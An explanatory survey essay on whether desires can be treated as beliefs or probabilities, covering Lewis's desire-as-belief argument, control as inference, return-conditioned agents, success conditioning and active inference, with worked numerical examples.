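Subjectivism has a well-known problem with disagreement. If you say that hiring Meane is good and I say that it isn't, we seem to be reporting two compatible facts about ourselves. Hájek and Pettit reply that we may still have something to discuss if we both assume that our minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then suggest that one of us had made a mistake.

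It is less clear that subjectivism reduces desire to belief. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", then believing it presupposes an attitude of approval, which the belief can hardly replace. The consequentialist version avoids this problem, but under it an agent that knew all its own probabilities and could do the arithmetic would be certain which act was right. Its beliefs about rightness would then all have probability 0 or 1, while its desires could have any strength in between.

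### Does getting what you want change its desirability?

Lewis defended Invariance by considering complete worlds. If a description leaves open what is good, learning more about goodness can change how desirable the described situation seems. But a complete world includes the facts about what is good. Lewis said that he would have to call a world good if pain were the only good thing in it and we were all about to suffer it forever. He was sure that this wasn't the actual world, but his certainty affected only the probability he gave it, not its value.

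Bradley and Stefánsson object that Lewis's argument needs worlds that include claims about their own desirability. These claims would have to cover whether it is good that pain is good, whether that is good in turn, and so on, up to a claim about the goodness of the whole world, including that claim itself. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such propositions exist.

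They also argue that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's usual scale, on which a proposition that is bound to be true has desirability 0, since it is no news at all. By the averaging rule, for any proposition B,

P(B)V(B) + P(not-B)V(not-B) = 0

so V(B) approaches 0 as B becomes certain. Suppose that surviving the day is 1,000 units better for you than dying. If you thought the chances were even, survival would be worth 500 and death −500. If you are 99.9% sure of surviving, survival is worth only 1 and death is worth −999. Socrates says something similar in Plato's *Symposium*, where he holds that people desire only what they lack.

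Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that Jeffrey and Joyce nevertheless accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. The disagreement depends on how we define the desirability of A for someone who has learned B. One definition is V(A and B), which measures how good the situation is. On this definition, learning A doesn't change the desirability of A. The other definition subtracts V(B), because the agent already knows B, and so measures how much A would add to the situation. On that definition, the desirability of A falls to 0 once the agent learns A.

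Giving up Invariance is not enough to save the desire-as-belief thesis. If everything you learn has the same desirability once you learn it, then the thesis requires you to be equally confident, whatever you learn, that it is good. If you learned that Ann had drowned, you would have to be as confident that her drowning was good as you would have been about her rescue if you had learned that she was saved. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by also letting the propositions about goodness change their content as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do, and they show that a version of the thesis with degrees of goodness is then consistent with Jeffrey's theory. The ranking of worlds can stay the same while only the numbers and the zero point change.

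Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, showed how to keep both the thesis and Invariance. They divide each world into a factual part and an evaluative part and assume that the agent treats the two as independent. If A is purely factual and A* purely evaluative, learning any purely factual proposition leaves P(A*) unchanged, so the equation V(A) = P(A*) still holds. Your colleague's remark is not a counterexample, because "A or A*" mixes fact and value.

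This means that no purely factual discovery can change the agent's mind about what is good. An agent would break this rule if it took its colleagues' decision to hire Meane as evidence of his merits. Bradley and List also think the thesis is least objectionable for complete factual descriptions. For broader propositions, how desirable a proposition is may differ from how strongly the agent believes it is good.

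Bradley and List would give up Invariance where facts and values are correlated. They give the example of judging athletes by their results in a decathlon. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump would prefer athletic ability to depend more on jumping than on sprinting. If they learn they will run a very fast 100 metres, they might prefer the opposite. Bradley and List conclude that the proof works only where we have reason to doubt Invariance.

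### Effects instead of evidence

Other critics object to Lewis's use of evidential decision theory. Graham Oddie argued in 1994 that a version of the thesis is compatible with causal decision theory. Invariance fails for the value this theory gives to acts. In the prisoners' dilemma against a twin, suppose you first think your twin is equally likely to be nice or nasty. The causal value of acting nastily is then 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. Once you learn that you will act nastily, you are 90% sure that your twin will too, and the value falls to 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6.

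Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but he used Jeffrey's theory here because he wanted to measure how desirable a state of affairs is, whether or not anyone can bring it about. Winning a million dollars, for example, is desirable even for somebody who can do nothing to win it. Switching to causal decision theory also doesn't help in the case of Ann and Bob, because the effects of saving both are still about twice as good as the effects of saving one. And some formulations of causal decision theory still allow a version of Lewis's proof.

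*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) strengthened Lewis's result and then suggested three ways to avoid its conclusion. The first was to use causal decision theory. The second was to argue that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, and the third was to argue that decision theory can't express what Hume's opponents believe. The second reply seems weak if the thesis is about perfectly rational agents, as Bradley and Stefánsson think it should be. They point out that no theorem is needed to show that ordinary people sometimes fail to want what they believe is good.

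### Besires

If besires exist, someone's belief that it would be good to help a neighbour might be the same state as their desire to help. Lewis regarded this as equivalent to saying that the belief and the desire necessarily go together. His proof therefore applies to besires if and only if their strength as desires must always equal the agent's confidence in a fixed proposition about goodness.

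Besires can be compatible with Michael Smith's account of direction of fit, even though he thought that beliefs give way to contrary perceptions and desires survive them. One state can't do both in response to the same perception, but a besire doesn't have to, because its belief and its desire have different contents. Seeing that nobody has helped the neighbour is contrary to the desire that someone help, but it is no evidence that helping would be bad, so the belief and the desire can both survive it.

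Smith's main objection uses this difference in content. If believing that helping is good differs from being disposed to help, someone should be able to have the belief without the disposition. People with depression often seem to be in this position. They still believe that helping would be good and can explain why, but they no longer have any inclination to help. If the belief remains when the desire has gone, the two are separate states.

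A defender of besires could reply that the depressed person still has the besire, but depression stops it from having its usual effects. This is hard to combine with the common view that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, because the depressed person seems to have lost that disposition. The claim that besires exist would be easier to defend if it covered only people whose motivation is working normally. But Smith allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to occur together, so he could accept that they do in such people and still hold that they are separate states.

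### What a designer could still build

Smith's objection is about human psychology, so it wouldn't prevent someone from designing an agent whose beliefs and desires could never separate. Lewis's theorem would still limit the design. The designer couldn't give the agent one stored number for each A and use it both as the agent's confidence that A is good and as its desire for A, if all of the following were true:

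- The meaning of "A is good" stays fixed.
- The agent is unsure what is good.
- It updates by the ordinary rule on any evidence, including mixtures of fact and value.
- Learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged.

The agent could instead store the probabilities of the four rows in the earlier table and calculate both numbers from them. After the colleague's remark, it would report 2/3 when asked how likely it was that hiring Meane would be good, and 1/2 when asked how much it wanted him hired. If it then learned for certain that hiring him would be good, both numbers would rise to 1 without anyone adjusting its values separately. In that sense its desires would reduce to its beliefs, though conditional ones.

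The designer would still have to decide which worlds count as good. Two designers could give their agents the same probability for every possible world but different lists of good worlds, and the agents would want different things. Someone who believes in objective goodness would say that at least one of the lists was mistaken, while a Humean would say that the agents only had different desires.

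## Can a goal be written as a probability and pursued by inference?

In Price's version of desire-as-belief, the desirability of any act is the probability of a single proposition G given that act. Decision analysts and computer scientists reached the same formula by starting from a utility function. They call the proposition "success" or "meeting the target", and they choose its probabilities to reproduce that function.

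This is easy to do if the utilities have a lowest value m and a highest value M. Let the probability of success given outcome x be

P(success|x) = [U(x) − m] / (M − m)

Averaging over the possible outcomes of an act a gives

P(success|a) = Σₓ P(x|a) P(success|x) = [EU(a) − m] / (M − m)

The right-hand side is expected utility with a new unit and zero point, so the act most likely to succeed also has the highest expected utility. In the umbrella example, getting wet has a 0% chance of success, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a 50% chance, and staying dry with free hands has a 100% chance. Taking the umbrella succeeds 50% of the time, and leaving it succeeds 40% of the time.

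Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, used this rescaling to make decisions with software that could only compute probabilities. A belief network is a diagram of how some variables depend on others, and algorithms use it to compute the probability of one variable given others. In Cooper's example, a hidden fact starts with a probability of 0.4, and a signal raises this to about 0.62. Adding 3 to each outcome's value and dividing by 10 turns it into a probability of success.

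| | Value if fact true | Value if fact false | P(success) if true | P(success) if false | P(success) after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Act 2 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

Act 1 is better, and converting 0.51 back to the original scale gives its expected value of 2.1.

Cooper's method computes the probability of success for each act. One can also reason backwards, by assuming success and computing how likely each act is to have led to it. If the two acts are equally likely beforehand, Act 1 has a probability of 0.51/(0.51 + 0.38), or 57%, given success. The better act is more probable, but an agent that picked its acts with these probabilities would take the worse act 43% of the time.

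### What the target might be

*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) interprets utility as a probability of success in choices about money. In its example, a man called Nemo has a target but isn't sure what it is, and U(x) is his probability that x is enough to meet it. Any right-continuous utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the mathematical form of such a probability, so some uncertain target always fits it. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that its prize meets the target.

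Suppose Nemo's utility for £x is √x/10, for prizes up to £100. He prefers a certain £36, with utility 0.6, to a 50% chance of £100, with expected utility 0.5. Economists would call him risk averse. If his utilities are read as probabilities of meeting an uncertain target, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the target is £36 or less, so taking the gamble would lower his chance of meeting it from 60% to 50%. Castagnoli and Li Calzi joke that Nemo is risk averse because he "believes in Murphy's Law", since they regard low targets as a pessimistic standard of comparison.

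Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's theory. If an agent obeys Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. A commercial firm's target is uncertain, for example, because it has to guess what its customers require, whereas a government contractor often has exact specifications to meet. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that targets may be easier to think about than utilities, since the agent only has to judge probabilities.

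The commercial firm's utility depends on a belief. If it learns more about its customers, the utility it assigns to each product changes without any separate adjustment to its values. Nemo's case is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that his target could be what he would get by walking away from the lotteries, a minimum he needs but knows only roughly, or what somebody in his position can fairly expect. They don't find any of these completely convincing. If Nemo could not learn anything about his target from any observation, then U still describes his taste for money rather than a belief, even if we call it a probability.

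The equivalence with ordinary expected utility also requires the target to be independent of the outcomes. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an investor who cares about inflation. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely. One investment returns 6% if inflation is low and nothing if it is high, and a second does the reverse. A 6% return is certain to meet the investor's target if inflation is low, but has a 20% chance of meeting it if inflation is high. A return of nothing never meets it. The first investment therefore succeeds with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.1. An observer who assumed the same target in both cases would infer that low inflation was five times as likely as high. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark and the acts are independent.

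### Assuming success

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents can learn to act from numerical rewards, which usually come at many steps and add up. In control as inference, a designer assumes that the agent succeeded at every step and computes which actions it would then probably have taken. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the idea to work by Attias in 2003 and by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) connects the idea's usual modern form to Todorov's research on optimal control.

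Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought these approaches together in one framework. Each step has a success variable, and its probability is

P(success|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

where r(s,a) is the reward for act a in state s, and exp(r) means e to the power r. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this. The advantage of the exponential is that exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂). The probability of succeeding at every step therefore depends only on the total reward.

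Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, argue that only an exponential relation will do. They require rewards to be real numbers that satisfy two conditions:

- Rewards add up. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had coffee.
- More probable events have higher rewards.

Probabilities multiply where these rewards add, so the function f that converts a probability into a reward must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only increasing functions that do so are positive multiples of the logarithm, which gives r = k log P for some positive k, or P = exp(r/k). Since −log P is the standard measure of the information in an event, a low reward on this account is the same thing as a large surprise.

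The second condition is reasonable for an agent's own acts, because an agent that wants to do something is more likely to do it. It is much less reasonable for events the agent doesn't control, such as rain, which doesn't become more likely because a farmer wants it.

### The exponential policy

If each act has a definite reward, the agent's policy follows from Bayes' rule. Let π₀(a) be the prior policy, which gives the probability that the agent would take act a by default. Let β be a positive number, called the temperature, that sets how much a unit of reward matters. Taking the probability of success as proportional to exp(r(a)/β), the probability of each act given success is

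π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(b) exp(r(b)/β) over all the acts b. For example, suppose two acts are equally likely by default and have rewards of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better act 73% of the time. At 0.1 it almost always does, and at very high temperatures it just follows its default.

The same policy solves a different problem. Suppose the agent wants a high average reward but pays a cost for departing from its default, so that it maximises

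Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The second sum is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how far π is from π₀. If π* is the exponential policy above, the whole expression equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best choice. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) interpret the penalty as the cost of working out what to do, which an agent with limited resources can't ignore. (Developers also tune language models with a penalty of this kind, for drifting from the original model.)

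The policy depends only on the product of π₀(a) and exp(r(a)/β), so a change in the reward can offset a change in the prior. If we multiply each π₀(a) by any positive number g(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and subtract β ln g(a) from each reward, the policy stays the same. This is why Levine can assume without loss of generality that every act is equally likely beforehand.

For instance, one agent takes its first act 90% of the time by default and gets the same reward from both acts. Another favors neither act by default but gets β ln 9, or about 2.2β, more reward from the first. Both take the first act 90% of the time. Halving the temperature β without changing the rewards leaves the first agent at 90% but raises the second to 98.8%. However, this example replaces a default tendency with a reward, and the default tendency, π₀, need not include any belief about the world.

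### Success through luck

The method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose act A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while act B gives a reward of 2 for certain. The agent has no default preference between them, and the temperature is 1.

| | Act A | Act B | Probability of A given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 1 | 2 | |
| P(success), linear: payment/10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
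| P(success), exponential: exp(payment − 10) | 0.10004 | 0.00034 | 99.7% |

The linear encoding favours B, as expected utility does, but the exponential encoding overwhelmingly favours A. It gives a payment of 2 only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of counting as success, whereas the payment of 10 always counts.

Assuming success changes more than the probabilities of the acts. If the agent takes A and succeeds, it almost certainly won the 10, so conditioning on success raises the probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.9996. Levine describes the result as an agent that assumes it has some control over how the world behaves, subject to a penalty for departing from the true odds. One can see this in the value that the method assigns to A, which is

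ln(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰) ≈ 7.7

The agent expects to receive almost 10 from A and subtracts a penalty of 2.3 for revising the odds. That gives A a value of about 7.7. B is worth 2, so A looks much better to the agent.

Under the linear encoding, success with A also implies that the agent won, but this inference doesn't distort the comparison between acts, because the prize of 10 is already weighted by its true probability. The exponential encoding sets too small a penalty for assuming good luck. Treating a 10% chance as a certainty incurs a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, whether the prize is 10 or 10,000.

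Equivalently, the agent mistakenly maximises the expected value of exp(r) instead of r. It still maximises expected utility, but its utility function makes it risk-seeking. Someone who really had that utility function would be right to choose A.

Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. A temperature above about 6.6 makes B the more probable choice, but at a temperature of 10 the agent still takes B only 51% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which should make the agent choose better, makes its values for uncertain acts less accurate. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent judges each act by its best possible outcome.

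Some gambles produce a smaller error. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example in which each act yields a reward of either 1 or 0. If the two acts have chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of yielding 1, assuming success gives the better act a probability of 68.5%, while weighting each act by the exponential of its average reward gives 69.0%. When the only possible rewards are 1 and 0, the ranking is always correct, because the act more likely to yield 1 is better on any increasing utility scale.

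### Holding luck fixed

The difficulty disappears when every act has a certain outcome, since there is then no luck for the agent to revise. For other cases, Levine proposes a variational method. Instead of computing the exact probabilities given success, a variational method finds the closest match to them within a limited family of distributions. Levine limits the family to distributions in which chance events keep their true probabilities and only the policy can vary. The best policy is then

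π(a) = π₀(a) exp(E[r|a]/β) / Z

where E[r|a] is the expected reward of act a. For A and B, the exponentials are e¹ and e², so the agent takes B 73% of the time.

This works, but only because the designer has told the program which variables are the agent's acts and which are chance. Assuming success doesn't distinguish between them. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) concludes that planning in a world with chance events is a distinct type of inference, which doesn't correspond exactly to any of the standard types that researchers had used for it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes a correction that adds an entropy term to the calculation, which turns it back into maximising expected reward. (The title refers to active inference, a theory that also treats goals as probabilities.)

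Ortega and Braun make the distinction between acts and chance explicit by giving each its own temperature. If μ is 1 divided by the temperature for chance, the value of an act is (1/μ) ln E[exp(μr)]. B is worth 2 whatever μ is, but the value of A depends on how the agent treats chance:

| μ | How the agent treats chance | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Chance always gives the best outcome | 10 |
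| 1 | Chance leans towards good outcomes | 7.7 |
| 0 (in the limit) | Chance follows its true probabilities | 1 |
| −1 | Chance leans towards bad outcomes | 0.11 |
| Unlimited, negative | Chance always gives the worst outcome | 0 |

Only the middle row agrees with expected utility. Using one temperature for everything, as simple conditioning on success does, treats the environment as if it shared the agent's goal. Negative values of μ treat the environment as an opponent, and some engineers design controllers this way when they must cope with errors in their models.

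Tolpin avoids the problem by inferring policies instead of courses of events. Each policy's weight is the exponential of its expected reward, so a policy can't gain weight from a lucky run. The most probable policy is always one with the highest expected reward, but an agent that samples policies by these weights will sometimes pick a worse one.

Tolpin's method also differs from Levine's when the agent can face the same choice repeatedly. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take a useless act that gives no reward and may return it to the same choice. At a temperature of 1, Tolpin's method gives the policy of taking the useless act a probability of 27%, however likely the act is to lead back. Levine's method also rewards randomness in the agent's later choices, which favors the useless act because the agent may get to choose again. If the act leads back 90% of the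 time, the agent takes it on about 78% of its visits. The agent still eventually collects the reward about 74% of the time under Levine's method, compared with 73% under Tolpin's.

### Agents that ask for a high return

The same mistake appeared in agents that learn from records of past behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known of these, the Decision Transformer, in 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, they trained a network on sequences of states, acts and returns, where a return is the total reward still to come. The user enters a high return, and the network predicts the acts that would go with it, without having to estimate how good each act is.

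A network trained on many choices between A and B and asked for a return of 10 would always choose A, because B never returns 10. Its average return would then be 1. Asking for 2 would lead it to choose B, but we would have to know already that 2 was the right return to ask for.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a gambling game. One act always pays 1, and two others are gambles that lose money on average. The training data contain all three equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, so among the records with a return of 1, a third come from that gamble and two thirds from the safe act. That gamble loses 2.5 on average, so an agent that copies the acts in these records averages ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17. More data can't help, because the proportions stay the same.

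They also proved that such an agent can reliably achieve the return it is asked for if and only if learning that a course of events reached that return does not change the probabilities of the chance events along the way. Earlier researchers had mostly missed the problem because they tested these agents on simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little or no part.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a record's group doesn't help to predict chance events. One network sorts the records into groups, a second is trained to predict the next state from the group, and the first is trained to make that prediction harder. ESPER then replaces each record's return with the average return of its group. The records of A would form one group with an average of 1 and those of B another with an average of 2, so a network given the highest return as its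 target would choose B.

| Task (best possible expected score is 1) | Conditioning on returns | Estimating values (CQL) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over only three training runs, but the gap in the gambling game is far larger than the variation between runs. ESPER therefore fixes the problem on these tasks, but it has to learn which events were luck from the data.

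The original method still has this weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it as a fundamental limitation. It cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including nearly deterministic outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents conditioned on returns may also fail when the best course of action has to be pieced together from several records.

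Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, is more positive about a version in which success is a yes-or-no event and the agent copies the acts in its successful records. Russo proves that doing this exactly never lowers the agent's chance of success. The improvement depends on how much the acts differ in their chances of success. If two acts succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505 and the agent starts by taking each half the time, one round of copying raises its success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gap to the best policy.

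The guarantee applies to whatever event the designer calls success. Suppose the agent starts by choosing A and B equally often, earning 1.5 on average. If the designer marks each record as a success with probability equal to its payment divided by 10, the agent will then choose B two thirds of the time and earn 1.67 on average. If only a payment of 10 counts as success, the agent will always choose A. Its chance of getting 10 doubles from 5% to 10%, which is consistent with Russo's theorem, but its average payment falls to 1. Russo warns of this risk when designers count any return above some threshold as a success.

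When a language model writes an answer, each word or part of a word it chooses is added to the text, so its choices fully determine the finished answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that one can read the usual ways of training language models on human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. But Paster and colleagues count conversation among the tasks that involve chance, and a recorded conversation can end well because of what the other person happened to say.

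## Does active inference replace values with predictions?

Control as inference adds a success variable to the agent's model and computes which acts are likely given success. Active inference, a theory associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no such variable. It describes a goal as observations the agent expects to make, and the agent acts to make those expectations come true. Some supporters conclude that goals are just beliefs about the future, which would mean that an agent doesn't need utilities.

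The theory began as an account of living things. A human body survives only within a narrow range of temperatures, so nearly every reading from a living person is close to 37°C. A reading of 30°C would be improbable and so have high surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of probability. Friston's free energy principle describes living things and other self-organising systems as keeping their surprisal low.

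To do this, an agent uses a generative model, a set of probabilities for how the hidden states of the world change and what observations each state produces. The agent uses this model to infer the likely causes of its observations. Exact inference is usually too hard, so it looks for beliefs that minimise a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprisal. Reducing free energy improves the agent's beliefs and lowers the upper limit on its surprisal.

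Suppose an agent expects its body temperature to be 37°C but senses that it is 35°C. It can remove the mismatch by changing its expectation or by putting on a coat. An agent that always changed its expectations would freeze, but it has to change some of them to learn. So it must hold others fixed whatever the evidence and act to fulfil them. In active inference, these fixed expectations are the agent's prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a goal.

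### One decision, step by step

To choose between acts, the agent gives each one a score called its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) sets out two equivalent formulas for it. One of them, for an act a with a single observation to follow, is

G(a) = D(Q(o|a) ‖ C(o)) + Σₛ Q(s|a) H[P(o|s)]

Here Q(o|a) is the probability the agent predicts for observation o if it does a, and C(o) is the probability its prior preference gives to o. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second term, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state s.

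For example, suppose a forager can eat one berry from one of three bushes. Ripe berries taste sweet and unripe ones taste sour. The forager's prior preference gives sweet a probability of 0.9 and sour 0.1. The berries on bush A are either all ripe or all unripe, and the forager thinks these equally likely. It knows that half the berries on bush B are ripe, and 60% of those on bush C. It then works through five steps:

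1. It predicts the hidden state, which is the kind of bush it will be eating from. Only bush A leaves this uncertain.
2. It predicts the taste. The chance of a sweet berry is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C.
3. It computes the risk. For A and B this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.
4. It computes the ambiguity. If the forager knew what kind of bush A was, it would know the taste, so A has none. The taste of a berry from B would still be a coin toss, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69.
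5. It adds the two and picks the bush with the lowest total.

| | Chance of sweet | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush A | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Bush B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Bush C | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The forager eats from bush A, although a berry from C is more likely to be sweet. (In some versions the agent samples its act with probability proportional to exp(−G), and the forager would then choose A 47% of the time.) The other formula shows why:

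G(a) = −(expected value of ln C(o)) − (expected information gain)

The information gain is how much the observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. One taste would reveal what kind of bush A is, for an information gain of 0.69. The gain is zero for B and C, because the forager has nothing to learn about them.

An expected-utility maximiser values information only when it might lead to a better choice later. This forager values information even if it will never eat another berry. With ln C(o) as its utility and no bonus for information, it would choose bush C, but with the bonus it does so only if its prior preference makes sweet more than 1,024 times as probable as sour.

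### A preferred distribution is not a utility function

Active inference differs from expected utility in more than its bonus for information. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, point out that Bayesian inference by itself has no notion of a goal. They therefore give the agent a separate "desire distribution", C, and distinguish two ways of pursuing it. An agent with an evidence objective maximises the average of ln C(o), while one with a divergence objective tries to make its predicted distribution match C.

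These can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent's desire distribution gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.7 and outcome 2 a probability of 0.3. The agent can take a sure act, which always yields outcome 1, or a gamble, which yields outcome 1 with probability 0.7 and outcome 2 otherwise.

| | Average of ln C (higher is better) | Divergence from C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure act | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 |
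| Gamble | 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 | 0 |

The evidence objective favours the sure act, and the divergence objective favours the gamble because it matches the desired proportions exactly. The two objectives are related by

divergence = −(average of ln C) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes)

so an agent that minimises divergence also gets a bonus for keeping its future unpredictable. Here the bonus is 0.61, enough to outweigh the better outcome.

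No utility function over the two outcomes could produce this preference. Getting outcome 2 for certain has a divergence of 1.20, so the agent ranks the gamble above both of its possible outcomes. But the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can never be higher than all of them. The preference also violates Bolker's Averaging axiom, so it doesn't fit Jeffrey's theory either.

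It can also be costly. Suppose the agent learns that the gamble will give it outcome 1. If it judges its options afresh, it faces a divergence of 0.36, which a new draw would bring back to zero. It should be willing to pay a little for the new draw, and then to pay again once that draw is settled. An agent could avoid this by committing to a plan in advance, but someone who simply wants outcome 1 more than outcome 2 has no reason to pay for a new draw.

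The difference matters less when one outcome is strongly preferred. Both objectives favour the sure act once the desire distribution gives outcome 1 a probability above about 0.88. They also agree whenever every act has a certain outcome, because there is no entropy to reward. In a simulation, Millidge and colleagues gave an agent a desire distribution with two peaks. Under the evidence objective, the agent's predictions formed a narrow spike at the higher peak, while under the divergence objective they reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

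They think the divergence objective might explain probability matching, a puzzle about human choices. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, people often choose the worse one about 10% of the time, although they would win more by never choosing it. However, the explanation depends on which distribution of outcomes we assume people want. If the only outcomes are winning and not winning, someone who wants to win exactly 82% of the time will pick the better option on 90% of trials, but someone who wants to win 90% of the time or more will always pick it.

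### When active inference maximises reward

A designer can build a prior preference out of rewards. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, with Friston among the authors, make the preferred probability of each state s proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is its reward. In this formula β is the inverse of a temperature, so a high β concentrates the preference on the states with the highest reward. They then prove that active inference chooses acts with the highest expected reward under these conditions:

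- β increases without limit, so that differences in expected reward outweigh any bonus for entropy or information.
- The agent already knows how its acts affect the world.
- If states are hidden, the agent infers them exactly.
- The agent plans only one step ahead, or it uses a recursive version of the theory called sophisticated inference.

If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses the one that keeps the widest range of future states possible and, when states are hidden, makes its observations most informative.

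The proof takes the limit as β grows because the score can become infinite if the preference gives an outcome zero probability. If the forager gave sour berries zero probability, every bush would have infinite risk, since any of them might yield a sour berry, and the forager would have no basis for choosing among them.

The last condition is needed because the standard version scores fixed sequences of acts. Suppose going left takes the agent to a red room or a blue room at random, and it wins only if it then presses the button that matches the room. Going right takes it to a room where either button wins 60% of the time. Each fixed plan that starts by going left, such as "go left and press red", wins half the time, so an agent using the standard version goes right. An agent using sophisticated inference takes into account that it will see the room before it presses a button, so it goes left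 and always wins.

These results show that active inference can do the job of a reward function, at least in theory. But the agent needs a ranking of states by reward before it can have the right prior preference. The designer still has to work out what that ranking should be, even if it is written as a probability distribution.

### Is expected utility a special case?

Friston and his colleagues make a stronger claim, that active inference reduces to expected utility theory when one removes some of its terms. In the forager's case, removing the information gain leaves only the average of ln C, which is an expected utility. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) argues that any behaviour meeting certain physical assumptions about how living things interact with the world minimises risk and ambiguity. If so, agents don't need a separate motive for curiosity, because seeking information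 is already part of the formula.

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) tests this claim on examples that its supporters had used. In one of them, a reward is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it enters. The arm with the reward is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. The agent can use its first move to look at a cue that shows where the reward is. An agent maximising expected utility would do so, because looking first is worth 1, while guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Supporters of active inference had said that such an agent would be indifferent to the cue.

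In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm, so guessing yields a total reward of 2 or 0 and looking first yields 1. An agent whose utility equals its reward really is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent prefers to look first. For example, if its utility is the square root of its total reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and looking first has a utility of 1. Economists have long treated risk aversion as an ordinary feature of utility functions, so Kuhn objects to comparisons that leave it out.

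Kuhn also gives a case where active inference does less well. A paraglider can try to climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 60% chance of success, or one 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance. If the reward is the height reached in km, both options have an expected reward of 0.6, and their outcomes have the same entropy. Active inference is therefore indifferent between them, while a cautious agent with a square-root utility function prefers the lower mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the higher one.

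This seems less damaging than it first appears, because a designer could base the prior preference on the square root of the height, and active inference would then choose the lower mountain too. Kuhn considers this option but thinks that utility functions specific to each agent would be hard to reconcile with a theory meant to derive behaviour from physics. A defender of active inference can say that the theory covers cautious paragliders, but only by putting their attitude to risk into the prior preference.

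Kuhn then argues in the other direction, starting with an agent that maximises expected utility but can deliberate only a limited amount, as in Ortega and Braun's work. If we treat the solution to the agent's problem as a preferred distribution, and assume that this distribution doesn't depend on the act, the agent minimises divergence from it. When states are visible, it makes the same choices as an active inference agent with the same preferences. When states are hidden, the two agents' formulas differ by an entropy term.

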